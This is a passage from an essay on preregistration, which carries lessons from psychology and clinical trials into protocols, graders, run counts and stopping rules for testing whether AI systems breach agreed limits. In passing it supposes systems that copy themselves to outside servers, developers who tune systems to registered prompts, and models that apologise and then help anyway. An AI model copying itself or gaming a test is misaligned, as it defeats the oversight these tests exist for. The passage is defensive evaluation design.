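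Replication Index's critical blog post *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) credits the paper with shaking the foundations of mainstream psychology by suggesting that most published results could be false. The simulation shows how often a researcher who used all four freedoms would find an effect that wasn't there. It doesn't establish that most published results could be false, because it doesn't measure how many researchers use all four. However, such behaviour wasn't rare, since Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting.

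Simmons and his co-authors proposed six disclosure requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers, but did not propose preregistration at the time. One requirement was that authors decide, before they begin collecting data, when they will stop, and report that rule in the paper. Disclosure takes very little effort, but readers have to trust that the author remembers the original plan accurately and describes it honestly, and a dated record of the plan would remove most of that need for trust.

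### Review before the data exist

Psychology developed two versions of preregistration, and the evidence for them differs a good deal. In the ordinary version, often only the researcher reads the plan before the study is finished. In a Registered Report, the researcher sends the question and methods to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers can demand changes. If they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the researcher carries out the study as agreed.

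Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared results for the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. Support for that hypothesis was reported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

It is hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are right 96% of the time. Even if every hypothesis were true, some studies would miss the effect because they had too few participants. Unpublished failures and flexible analysis must account for much of the 96% figure.

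The gap between 96% and 44% doesn't measure the benefit of the format, though, because researchers chose which format to use. A guarantee of publication appeals most to researchers who expect a negative result or want to recheck a famous finding that looks shaky. More than half of the 71 Registered Reports were replications. Among the others, about half of the results were positive, so the replications explain only a small part of the gap. But those other reports may still have tested riskier ideas than ordinary papers do. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible factor, and the comparison can't support a much stronger conclusion.

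Registered Reports also combine several reforms. Reviewers improve the plan and later check whether the researcher followed it, and the journal promises to publish the result even if it is disappointing, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from writing the plan down.

### The weaker record of ordinary preregistration

Early evidence on ordinary preregistration looked fairly good. In 2019, Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz reported that 64% of results in preregistered psychology publications were positive, compared with 79% in others. The typical effect was also less than half as large (0.16 compared with 0.36). But their preregistered group included Registered Reports, so these figures don't describe ordinary preregistration alone.

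In 2024, Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or a journal badge for preregistration with 193 related studies that had not been preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found no support for any of these predictions. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a calculation of how many participants they needed.

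The researchers found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking or inventing a hypothesis to fit the results, but this doesn't prove that it is ineffective. The preregistered studies' larger samples also complicate the comparison, because a larger study is more likely to detect a real effect. Preregistered studies could therefore contain fewer false positives and more true ones, with the total staying about the same. Even so, studies with a preregistration badge did not show a drop in positive results like the one seen in Registered Reports.

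Part of the explanation may be that many researchers didn't follow their plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked all 27 studies that *Psychological Science*, a leading journal, published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Two had no deviations. Researchers disclosed every deviation in one study, only some in 15, and none in nine. The most common deviations concerned sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis, the same kinds of choices that raised the simulated false positive rate to 61%.

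Many of the changes may have been harmless or even sensible, and the researchers were still learning the practice. But a reader who saw the badge and didn't open the plan would have assumed the study had followed it.

### A paper on rigour loses its own claim to preregistration

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that seemed to prove the reformers right. Four laboratories developed 16 new findings and tried to replicate each other's work, using large samples, preregistration and open methods. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and presented this as evidence that these practices make findings more reliable.

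Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer reviewed the project's public records and objected. The laboratories had preregistered their individual experiments, but nobody had preregistered the overall analysis behind the paper's main claim, although the paper said otherwise. The project had also begun with a different question, whether effects tend to shrink as researchers repeat a study. It had no comparison group of laboratories working without the recommended practices, so it couldn't show that those practices caused the high success rate.

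The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. It cited the false statement about preregistration and said the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed that the statement was wrong but disputed the journal's other concerns. The team included Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, and Brian Nosek, perhaps the best-known advocate of preregistration.

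The retracted paper could truthfully describe its parts as preregistered, but readers and reviewers took this to cover the whole paper. Even experts who had spent years promoting preregistration made this mistake. Outsiders discovered it because they could read the dated records. The retraction doesn't mean that the 16 findings were false.

### Can a fixed plan rescue a bad study?

Some critics think psychologists have put too much faith in preregistration, even when researchers follow their plans perfectly. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that it doesn't address the field's deeper problem, which is weak theory. For example, the claim that stress affects memory fits both an experiment in which stress improves memory and one in which stress damages it, so neither result is much evidence about whether the underlying theory is right. Preregistering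 either experiment doesn't improve the theory. If a theory makes a precise prediction, it already determines what to test, so registration adds little.

Registering a study also doesn't correct a faulty measure. If a questionnaire meant to measure anxiety actually measures tiredness, it will still do so under a registered plan.

*The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* (Devezer et al., 2021) made a more mathematical objection. It showed that using the same data to choose an analysis and to test a hypothesis can be statistically valid if the calculation accounts for how the data influenced the choice. Reformers often say that researchers must never do this, and the paper showed that this rule is too broad.

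The tester whose twenty independent tests had a 64% chance of at least one false alarm could reduce that chance to just under 5% by demanding much stronger evidence, allowing each test an error rate of only 0.25% instead of 5%. This correction works even if the tester didn't say in advance which test would raise the alarm. Preregistration, however, doesn't correct a wrong statistical formula in a plan.

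Daniël Lakens, who co-wrote the comparison of Registered Reports, gives the most useful reply in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (2019). He draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, which holds that a test supports a claim only if it would probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. A researcher who is free to try twenty analyses will probably find support for almost anything, so a success is very weak evidence. For Lakens, the purpose of preregistration is to let other people judge how severe a test was, not to improve theories, and a preregistered test may still not be severe.

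This answers Szollosi and colleagues fairly well, as long as nobody treats registration as a mark of quality. It also answers part of Devezer's objection. The correction for twenty tests works only if readers know that there were twenty. An honest researcher could tell them, but in many studies the researcher has forgotten the number or would benefit from reporting a smaller one. A dated plan gives readers something to check the researcher's account against, though it doesn't reveal everything that happened beforehand.

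### What carries over to testing AI systems

The criticism about weak theory matters less for a breach test than the criticism about measurement. A tester can decide whether a system broke the rate rule by measuring how often the behavior occurs, without a theory of why it occurs. But if the grader mistakes harmless answers for prohibited help, preregistering the grading instructions will preserve the mistake.

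Medicine's experience also suggests that a registry needs someone whose job is to compare plans with reports. Journals endorsed good rules but left the checking to readers, who seldom had hours to spend on each trial. An AI developer accused of a breach would have a strong motive to check, and would probably find any deviation that helped its case. It would have no such motive when a test cleared its system, so another party, perhaps a rival state or an independent auditor, would need to check those results just as carefully.

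Timing is harder to police in AI research than in medicine. A trial has an obvious deadline for registration, the moment the first patient enrols. Søgaard and colleagues, who present their arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, see no such obvious deadline in research on language software. One of the philosophers also points out that researchers could explore first and register afterwards.

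To deal with this in machine learning, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that researchers register twice, once before they train a model and again before they try it on the data reserved for the final test. In a small interview study with no controlled comparison, machine learning researchers used the template on a practice problem, and several seemed likely to have overstated their model's accuracy without it. A breach tester could use a similar scheme, registering the question and the definition of a violation before any exploration, and then the exact prompts and number of runs before the first run whose result counts.

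AI tests take little time and effort to run, which also makes them easier to rehearse in secret. To rehearse a clinical trial, a company would have to recruit patients and doctors, who might talk. An AI tester can run a thousand prompts overnight and leave no trace outside a few computer logs, so they might register a protocol they already know will succeed. But a second laboratory can repeat the whole protocol within days if the tested version is still available, which would be impossible for a trial that took six years and 5,000 heart patients.

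The main difference between AI testing and drug trials is that an AI developer could use the plan to change the result. A developer that read the registered prompts could prepare its system for them, whereas a drug has the same effect on patients whether or not its manufacturer has read the registry. A breach protocol would therefore have to stay sealed at least until testing ended, unlike medical registries, which depend on being public.

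A test can be registered publicly while its details stay sealed. The public entry could name the tester, the system, the rule and the date, so that nobody could later pretend that an inconvenient test had never happened. The registrar would need to read the sealed protocol and reject a vague one, or testers would soon file descriptions as uninformative as the trial registrations that named a treatment only as "investigational drug".

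## What exactly would a breach test have to fix in advance?

A registrar needs some idea of what a complete protocol contains before rejecting one as vague. Researchers have published two templates for AI tests that would help, but they designed them for ordinary research and product testing, and a breach tester would have to make both templates stricter.

### Two published templates

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, data analysis, and conclusions. In step 3.2, the last before data collection, the evaluator registers the evaluation by depositing its goals, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository. In step 6.4, the evaluator completes the registration by filing a final report that explains any deviations from the plan.

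The evaluator may publish the registration, keep it private, or share it only with a trusted third party or review board. A breach tester needs the private option to keep the prompts from the developer, but privacy can remove a safeguard. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages people from running a study before registering it, because readers may ask for changes that can't be made to a finished study. A private protocol has this safeguard only if someone outside the testing team reads it and can demand changes.

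The order of the steps is a bigger problem. Evaluators prepare grading rubrics, build filters and run pilot tests at step 4.1, after registering. At step 5.1 they may revise the analysis and the rules for excluding data after looking through the data, as long as they document the changes. That is sensible for a company choosing a customer service bot, but a breach tester could follow every step and still write the exclusion rule after counting the violations. The rubric, the pilots and the exclusion rules would have to come before registration. Carro and colleagues accept that teams will often do tasks in a different order, so a tester could make this change without abandoning the template.

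One of their worked examples shows why the decision rule needs precise wording. They filled in the template for a finished study, in which Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that made GPT-3 produce false statements. The goal was to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to above 70%, and the search reached 74%. With only 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 70%, a case the success criterion doesn't cover.

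Vaccaro designed her template for experiments that treat models as research subjects, but its fields are closer to what a breach test needs. Researchers enter the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, and the limits on time and retries. They also enter the version and instructions of any grading model and explain how they will handle refusals and malformed answers. Finally, they declare that data collection has not begun.

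The most useful field covers pilot tests. It requires researchers to disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro describes a researcher who tries fifteen versions of a prompt and registers one. The researcher may have picked that version because it gave the expected result, though this isn't necessarily misconduct. A breach tester who tries fifteen ways of asking for help with a break-in should give the accused the same information, including whether the registered wording produced the most violations.

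Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilots. In a breach test, however, the lie would be a specific claim that the developer might be able to disprove, since it may have its own record of every request the tester's account sent.

A pilot can also reveal a problem that calls for a change. Vaccaro lets researchers register the change in advance, along with the condition that triggers it. For example, they might add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%. A breach tester could likewise register a longer time limit that applies if more than a stated share of pilot runs time out.

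### The system, the prompts and the effort

If the protocol doesn't identify the system exactly, the developer can reply that the accusation is about a different one. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the tester records the full version name and the dates of access. For a model that anyone can download, the tester can identify it more precisely by recording a hash of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if even one of the numbers changes.

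The tester must also state which safeguards are on. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tested 11 models on local machines with no moderation filters and no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's words), to measure what each model had learned to refuse without outside help. It used each model's fast mode rather than its slower reasoning mode, and listed every sampling setting, including a temperature of 0.7. The same set-up would suit testing a limit on downloadable models, whose users can remove the filters. It would be the wrong evidence against a company whose customers can reach the model only through a filter.

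Some providers don't let customers choose the temperature. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, the software recorded the requested value and used the provider's default where the temperature couldn't be changed. A protocol needs a fallback like this, or the tester will have to improvise one after testing has started.

The tester can register either the exact prompts or a rule for drawing them from a pool. The rule has to specify the pool, the number of prompts and the source of randomness. If the tester chooses the random seed, the number that determines the draw, they can try seeds until one produces an unusually provocative set. A better seed is a number that nobody knows at registration, such as the result of the next national lottery.

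Effort is harder to specify. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists many ways to improve a finished model's performance, such as giving it a command line, keeping the best of several attempts, or having several copies criticise each other's work. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. If the protocol doesn't specify how much effort to use, an accuser can keep adding tools and attempts until the system fails, and a developer testing its own system can just ask it a question without using any of these techniques.

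Under the rate rule, the tester's effort should match what people in the agreed class normally do, unless the agreement says otherwise. Under the absolute rule, a tester may reasonably try much harder, because one genuine escape decides the case. The protocol should still set a limit, since finding no escape after ten minutes is much weaker evidence than finding none after ten days.

### The grader

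A breach test has to specify the grading model's instructions as well as the model itself. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of professional ethics, defines a grader as a model together with its instructions and the list of fields it must fill in. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared nine ways of instructing four grading models in 27 languages and found little agreement across the models on which worked best. In Zhang's study, rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing changed a model's measured rate of harmful answers by 10.8 percentage points on average.

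*TenetBench* froze its grader before the main test and collected human verdicts only afterwards, so that they couldn't influence it. The paper acknowledges that any mistake in the frozen instructions therefore persists to the end. Before the freeze, the grader was checked on eleven constructed cases with known answers. It never returned "not violated" or "unclear" in 110 observations, so it apparently doesn't miss obvious violations. But a grader that answered "violated" every time would have done just as well. A breach tester also needs constructed innocent cases, to measure how often the grader would wrongly report a violation.

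The same grader can also give different verdicts on the same answers. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, a grader at temperature zero judged the same 100 answers four times with the same rubric and approved 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them. If the pass mark had been 50, the result would have depended on which run counted. A protocol therefore has to fix how many times the grader runs and how to combine the results.

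Changing the grader partway through is riskier still. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of attacks on safety filters, used one grading model while collecting answers and later regraded all of them with a stricter one. Every comparison kept its direction, but the measured success rates fell. That drop is acceptable to a researcher who only wants to know which of two conditions is worse, but not to a tester enforcing a 1% limit, because the limit is an absolute level.

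Those researchers also found that graders disagreed about answers that gave a working structure for an attack but left out the harmful part. The rubric for a breach test should include examples that settle such cases. It should also set out what happens when two graders disagree. If a human decides, that person shouldn't know the running total.

### Refusals, errors and timeouts

Tests of ability usually count a missing answer as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web browsing, also counts an answer as incorrect if the grader's verdict is unreadable. These defaults suit an exam because they never inflate the model's score. In a breach test, the equivalent default is "no violation found", which would count in the system's favor every time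 something crashed.

Crashes can be common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded roughly 27% of the trials in its analysis of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents work in a computer's command line, because of infrastructure failures. Suppose a breach tester loses the same share of 1,000 requests and finds 9 violations among the 730 that finish. The violation rate is 0.9% of all requests, which is within the limit, but 1.2% of the finished ones, which is over it.

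Testers also handle timeouts differently. On Terminal-Bench, the grader judges whatever the agent had done when time ran out, and 11.8% of those attempts pass. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of advanced programming, researchers discard and rerun any attempt that reaches the five-hour limit, even if it already has a grade. That may be fair when comparing programmers, but under the absolute rule it could destroy the evidence. A system might copy itself in the second hour and still be working at the five-hour limit, and the tester would discard that run. A breach tester should grade everything that happened before the interruption.

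A breach test should also fix in advance how it handles refusals. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, the software ends an attempt when it detects a phrase of apology or inability. The study reports the refusal rate separately, and a breach test should do the same. Ending the attempt is riskier, because a model can apologise and then help anyway, and the test could miss the breach.

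Whatever rules the tester chooses, the final report should state how many runs the tester attempted, graded, failed to grade, repeated and lost, as *HyperBrowseComp* recommends. Anyone can then recalculate the rate with a different rule.

### The threshold and the sentence it permits

The protocol has to specify how many violations in a given number of runs count as "more than 1 in 100." Otherwise, the two sides can disagree about whether 13 violations in 1,000 runs are a breach or bad luck.

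The tester should also register the sentence they may write if the count reaches the threshold, with blanks for the counts. Otherwise, they could use the same 30 violations in 1,000 runs to claim in a press release that the system "breaks the agreement", "is unsafe" or "helps criminals". The test supports only the first claim, and only for the version and safeguards tested.

A second sentence should say that a count below the threshold means "the test did not show a breach." Saying "the system complies" would usually be inaccurate, because a system that breaks the rule can pass by luck. A third sentence should declare the test void if too many runs fail.

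### A study that locked its criteria

The physics study shows how a lock works in practice. Each model read ten or twelve observations from a world with unfamiliar physics, worked out the rules, restated them, predicted new events and then reviewed its own work. In one of the three worlds, a steady push produces a steady speed, and an object stops when the push ends. For each world, the researcher locked the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts, and recorded a hash. Software recalculates the hash whenever anyone submits a change to the project.

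Some of the criteria left almost no room for judgement. The models had to avoid certain words, such as "energy", and a model failed even if it used a banned word only to deny that it applied. But in one world the OpenAI grader made mistakes in 16 of 18 disputed verdicts. It either reported banned words that weren't in the answer or objected to words that weren't on the list. A text search would have avoided both kinds of mistake. Where a program can make a check, the tester should register the program instead of asking a language model.

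The protocol called for two graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and for a human to review the disputed cases if the graders disagreed on more than 25% of verdicts. Disagreement exceeded 25% in all three worlds. The human sided with the OpenAI grader in 14 of 17 disputes in the world based on Aristotle's physics, but with the Anthropic grader in 10 of 12 in the world of steady pushes. A tester who used a pilot on one topic to choose the better grader could easily have picked the worse one for the next topic. Because the human reviewed only disagreements, any mistake that both graders made stayed in the results.

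For two of the three worlds, the main results come from a second locked round. After the first round, the researcher added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules, and more attempts passed. The researcher kept both versions on record and disclosed the change, which is good research practice. In a breach test, a second round with a new prompt could change the verdict, so the protocol would have to specify in advance whether anyone may run a second round and what happens to the first result.

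Software can also protect the analysis. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for models that read images, the scripts stop if a results file already exists, which makes it hard to quietly rerun an analysis with altered code. The audit also recorded every change of plan before computing the affected results, and kept the predictions that failed.

### Is a single fixed version arbitrary?

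A tester who registers one wording, one temperature and one grader has tested only one of thousands of possible combinations, and a different combination might have led to the opposite verdict.

Vaccaro accepts this as a real limitation. Her suggestion of registering a whole range of prompts and settings helps, but the verdict then depends on the rule for combining the results. Suppose a tester registers five ways of wording the requests and makes so many runs that chance hardly matters. Three imaginary systems produce these results under a 1% limit:

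| System | Violation rate under each wording | Mean | Verdict by mean | Verdict by majority of wordings | Verdict by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 3.2% | 1.1% | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| B | 0.1%, 0.2%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.3% | 0.78% | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| C | 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 1.6% | 0.6% | No breach | No breach | Breach |

A simple mean gives the rate for a population that uses the five wordings equally often. If hardly anyone would use the wording that produced 3.2%, it should get less weight, and the tester has to register the weights too. A majority rule doesn't account for how badly a system fails under each wording, so it would clear one that passed under three of the five wordings but gave prohibited help every time under the other two.

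The worst case suits a limit that should hold against determined attackers, who will look for the wording that works. But that standard gets stricter as the range of wordings grows. In a real test with limited runs, each extra wording also adds another chance of a false alarm, so the tester would need stronger evidence from each one.

A mean weighted by real use fits the rate rule best, because that rule limits how often something happens across a class of requests. If the pool of requests resembles what people send, a random draw from it applies the weighting automatically. The tester then needs a combining rule only for the graders and any settings that vary.

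Someone still has to choose the pool or the five wordings, so the objection never fully disappears. I think the best available answer is political rather than statistical.

 If both sides accept the range before testing begins, neither can easily call it arbitrary afterwards.

### A protocol for the rate rule

The one-page protocol below applies the invented rate rule to an invented product, System X. RUN COUNT and STOPPING RULE are blank because they depend on a calculation and on how much risk of error the parties will accept.

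| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Question | Does System X give prohibited help in more than 1 in 100 requests of the agreed class? |
| System | Version 4.2, through the public service, with the developer's filters and system prompt on. The software checks the version name after every reply and halts the test if it changes. |
| Prompts | Annex A contains 20,000 requests that a joint panel placed in the agreed class. The tester draws RUN COUNT of them without repeats, using the first national lottery result after registration as the seed. |
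| Effort | One attempt per request, with no tools, scaffold or follow-up messages. Replies may run to 4,000 tokens. |
| Sampling | The provider's default settings. |
| Violation | The reply contains at least one usable step of a kind listed in Annex B that the requester did not supply. Annex B includes borderline examples. |
| Graders | Two models, with the versions and instructions in Annex C, read each reply once. Human experts regrade every reply that either model flags or fails to grade, plus 200 random replies that both models clear. If they find a violation among the 200, they grade every reply. The experts decide by majority and do not see the running total. |
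| Refusals | Refusals and filtered requests stay in the total. They count as violations only if the reply also contains prohibited help. |
| Errors | The graders judge any partial reply. If no text arrives, the software tries twice more and then drops the request. If it drops more than 1 in 200 requests, the test is void. |
| Stopping | STOPPING RULE |
| Threshold | The tester finds a breach if a system with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100 would produce at least this many violations less than 1% of the time, given RUN COUNT and STOPPING RULE. |
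| Sentence if met | "System X, version 4.2, with its filters on, gave prohibited help in __ of __ requests from the agreed class. This meets the registered standard for a breach." |
| Sentence if not met | "The test did not show a breach." |
| Pilots | The tester sent 150 requests to version 4.1 and tried four sets of grading instructions. Annex D contains all the results. None of the 150 requests appears in Annex A. |
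| Changes | The tester dates and explains any change before seeing the results it affects, and reports the verdict under the original rule as well wherever possible. |

Some of these entries favour the developer. For example, testing each request only once doesn't account for users who keep trying, and an accuser could reasonably ask for three attempts. The parties would have to agree on the number of attempts and the contents of Annex A before registration. The annex would probably take longer to negotiate than everything else on the page.

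A protocol for the absolute rule would need a different definition of a violation, including what counts as a copy and what counts as an outside server. The effort entry would allow tools and long runs, and the tester would keep and grade every interrupted run. The threshold would be one event, which human experts would have to confirm from the original logs.

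## How many runs are enough, and when may testers stop?

The protocol for System X has two blanks, RUN COUNT and STOPPING RULE. To fill them in, the tester needs to know how often a system that complies with the rate rule would produce a given number of violations by chance. If the runs are independent and each has a chance p of producing a violation, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k violations in n runs is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ multiplied by the number of ways to pick k runs out of n.

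### Choosing a fixed number

A system with a true violation rate of exactly 1% complies, and it produces an average of 10 violations in 1,000 runs. It produces 13 or more in about 21% of tests, so 13 violations are weak evidence of a breach. It produces 16 or more in 4.8% of tests and 19 or more in 0.7%. The lowest count that supports a finding of breach is 16 at the 5% level and 19 at the 1% level, which System X's protocol uses.

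| Runs | Violations needed for a breach | Chance of accusing a system at 1% | Chance of catching a system at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 4.8% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.7% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 32 | 0.8% | 92% |

Under the stricter standard of proof, a test of 1,000 runs misses 38% of systems that break the rule at twice the permitted rate. A test of 2,000 runs misses only 8%.

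Smaller breaches are much harder to prove. The 2,000-run test would detect a system that breaks the rule in 1.5% of runs only about 38% of the time. A 90% chance of detecting it would require about 6,000 runs, and the same chance of detecting a system at 1.1% would require roughly 130,000. Halving the gap between the true rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The parties therefore have to agree on the smallest excess the test should reliably detect before anyone can choose a run count.

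### What a clean test shows

Suppose the developer wants to show that System X complies. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no violations would be slightly above 5% in 298 runs and 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, in 299. The developer therefore needs 299 runs without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and 459 for 99% confidence. For 95% confidence, the developer needs 473 runs if the protocol allows one violation and 628 if it allows two.

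Even a system with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. A developer who expects a few violations should register a longer test that allows for them.

Under the absolute rule, 10,000 runs without a violation let the tester say with 95% confidence only that the system copies itself in fewer than about 1 in 3,300 runs of that kind. If customers then start a million similar runs, the test result would still be consistent with the system copying itself in nearly 300 of them.

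### Stopping when the tally looks bad

All these figures assume that the tester fixes the number of runs and sticks to it. Suppose the tester plans 1,000 runs but checks the tally after every 200, and declares a breach as soon as the count would be significant at the 5% level in a test of that length. The tester would declare a breach at counts of 6, 9, 11, 14 and 16 at the five successive checks. A system that breaks the rule in exactly 1% of runs will reach one of these counts in 8.3% of tests, compared with 4.8% if the tester looks only at the end.

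If the tester checks after every run, the chance of a false alarm rises to a little over 20%. A single violation in the first five runs is then enough to cross the threshold, since a system with a 1% violation rate produces at least one that early only 4.9% of the time. Each check is another chance for the count to cross the threshold by luck. Early bad luck would often even out over later runs, but the tester has already stopped.

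The usual textbook figures are higher. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out exact results for repeated tests in 1969, including for yes-or-no data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a table for comparing two treatments at a nominal 5% level. The chance of a false positive is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten, 53% with 1,000, and 100% with unlimited looks. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives 19% for five looks, but that is Pocock's figure for ten.) The rate rule gives lower figures mainly because violations come in whole numbers. The tester has to round each threshold up, so the real chance of a false positive at each look is below 5%.

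Early stopping also exaggerates the violation rate. A tester who stops at 6 violations in 200 runs will report a rate of 3%, even if the true rate is 1%.

Testers can stop early without changing the error rates once the number of violations reaches the threshold. If the protocol calls for 2,000 runs and a threshold of 32, the tester can stop at the 32nd violation, because further runs can't reduce the count. The tester still shouldn't report the system's violation rate as 32 divided by the number of runs completed.

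### What medicine did about early looks

Doctors have a stronger reason to check results early than AI testers do, because patients may be dying on the worse treatment. Pocock surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had already examined results partway through. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

Pocock kept the repeated looks but required stronger evidence at each one. If the organisers plan five equally spaced looks and stop only for a result significant at the 1.58% level, the overall false positive rate stays at 5%. For ten looks, the level is 1.06%. They must choose the number of looks in advance. Pocock applied the method to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, the difference between them was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the 1.58% level, so he called it interesting but inconclusive.

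Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed another version in 1979. Their limits are very strict at first and relax towards the end, so the final threshold is close to that of a test with only one look. Statisticians call both methods group-sequential designs. The table applies their standard limits for five looks to the rate rule, again with up to 1,000 runs.

| Runs so far | Violations needed, no correction | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
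|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 400 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 600 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| 800 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Overall chance of accusing a system at 1% | 8.3% | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Pocock's limits catch bad systems sooner. A system that breaks the rule in 5% of runs would fail at the first look 88% of the time, compared with 30% under O'Brien and Fleming's limits. But a breach test's result should be hard for the accused to dismiss, and 7 violations in 200 runs look like weak evidence. O'Brien and Fleming's limits are probably the better choice unless runs are very expensive or dangerous.

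Interim analyses also add little to the length of a test. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial in intensive care, planned three analyses, after 90, 180 and 270 deaths, with significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. The two interim analyses raised the number of patients needed from 546 to 560. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found similarly small increases for yes-or-no data, the kind a breach tester collects.

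Group-sequential designs are awkward if the looks don't come on schedule. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this with alpha spending, which treats the permitted false positive rate (alpha) as a budget. The protocol sets how much of it the tester may have spent by any point in the test. Suppose the budget is 5% and the tester may spend it in proportion to the runs completed. After 200 of 1,000 runs, the tester may have spent 1%. A threshold of 6 violations would use 1.6%, which exceeds that, so the threshold has to be 7, which uses 0.4%. The remaining 0.6% carries over to the next look. The looks can come at any time, provided the tester doesn't choose the time based on the number of violations so far.

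These methods took a long time to become routine. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a two-page note in which McPherson explained the problem to doctors with two simple tables. In the 1970s, organisers seldom had results ready in time for an early look, and statisticians then argued for two decades about how best to spend alpha. European and American regulators endorsed the approach in 1998.

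### A test may adapt if the rules come first

Regulators now allow trials to change much more than their length. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) covers trials that drop a treatment, select a dose or enrol more patients in response to early results. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications". In nearly all cases, the protocol should describe these changes before the trial begins. One of the guidance's examples is PARADIGM-HF, a trial of a heart failure drug. The organisers planned to check the results after a third, a half and two-thirds of the expected deaths and hospital admissions. They stopped the trial at the third check because the drug's advantage had crossed the limit they had set in advance.

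*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft international guideline from ICH, the council through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. Under the draft, sponsors should specify the number and timing of looks at the data, the kind of change each look may trigger, the expected rule for making that change and the method of analysis. According to the draft, the false positive rate can more than double if sponsors change a trial's size because of the treatment effect seen so far and don't account for this in the analysis. The draft does not cover unplanned changes, even ones that an independent monitoring committee proposes after surprising results.

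Under the draft, sponsors should also justify choosing an adaptive design. Drug companies objected that this takes more effort than justifying an ordinary trial (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). E20 was apparently still a draft in mid-2026, since Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists a different guideline as the one the council's assembly adopted in final form. The council's next meeting is listed for November 17 and 18. Until E20 is final, existing regional guidance such as the FDA's remains valid.

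A breach test protocol can include a decision tree. For example, it might require another 1,000 runs if the first 1,000 produce between 14 and 18 violations, and set a threshold for the combined count that allows for the extra chance of finding a breach when testing twice. The FDA and ICH definitions exclude a second thousand that the tester thinks of only after seeing 17 violations, even if the runs themselves are identical.

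Someone has to see the tally to apply such a rule, but it shouldn't be the people who send the prompts or grade the replies. Pocock warned that showing interim results to investigators can affect their behaviour for the rest of the trial. In medical trials, an independent committee often reviews the figures, and in a breach test the registrar could do this.

### Wald's test: decide after every run

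In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald described a method that lets the tester check the results after every run. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. The tester compares two specific rates and keeps a running score of how much better one rate explains the results than the other.

Suppose a system with a 1% violation rate complies and one with a 3% rate clearly doesn't. The parties accept a 1% chance of accusing the first system and a 5% chance of clearing the second.

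1. The score starts at 1.
2. After a violation, the tester multiplies it by 3, because a violation is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%.
3. After a clean run, the tester multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.
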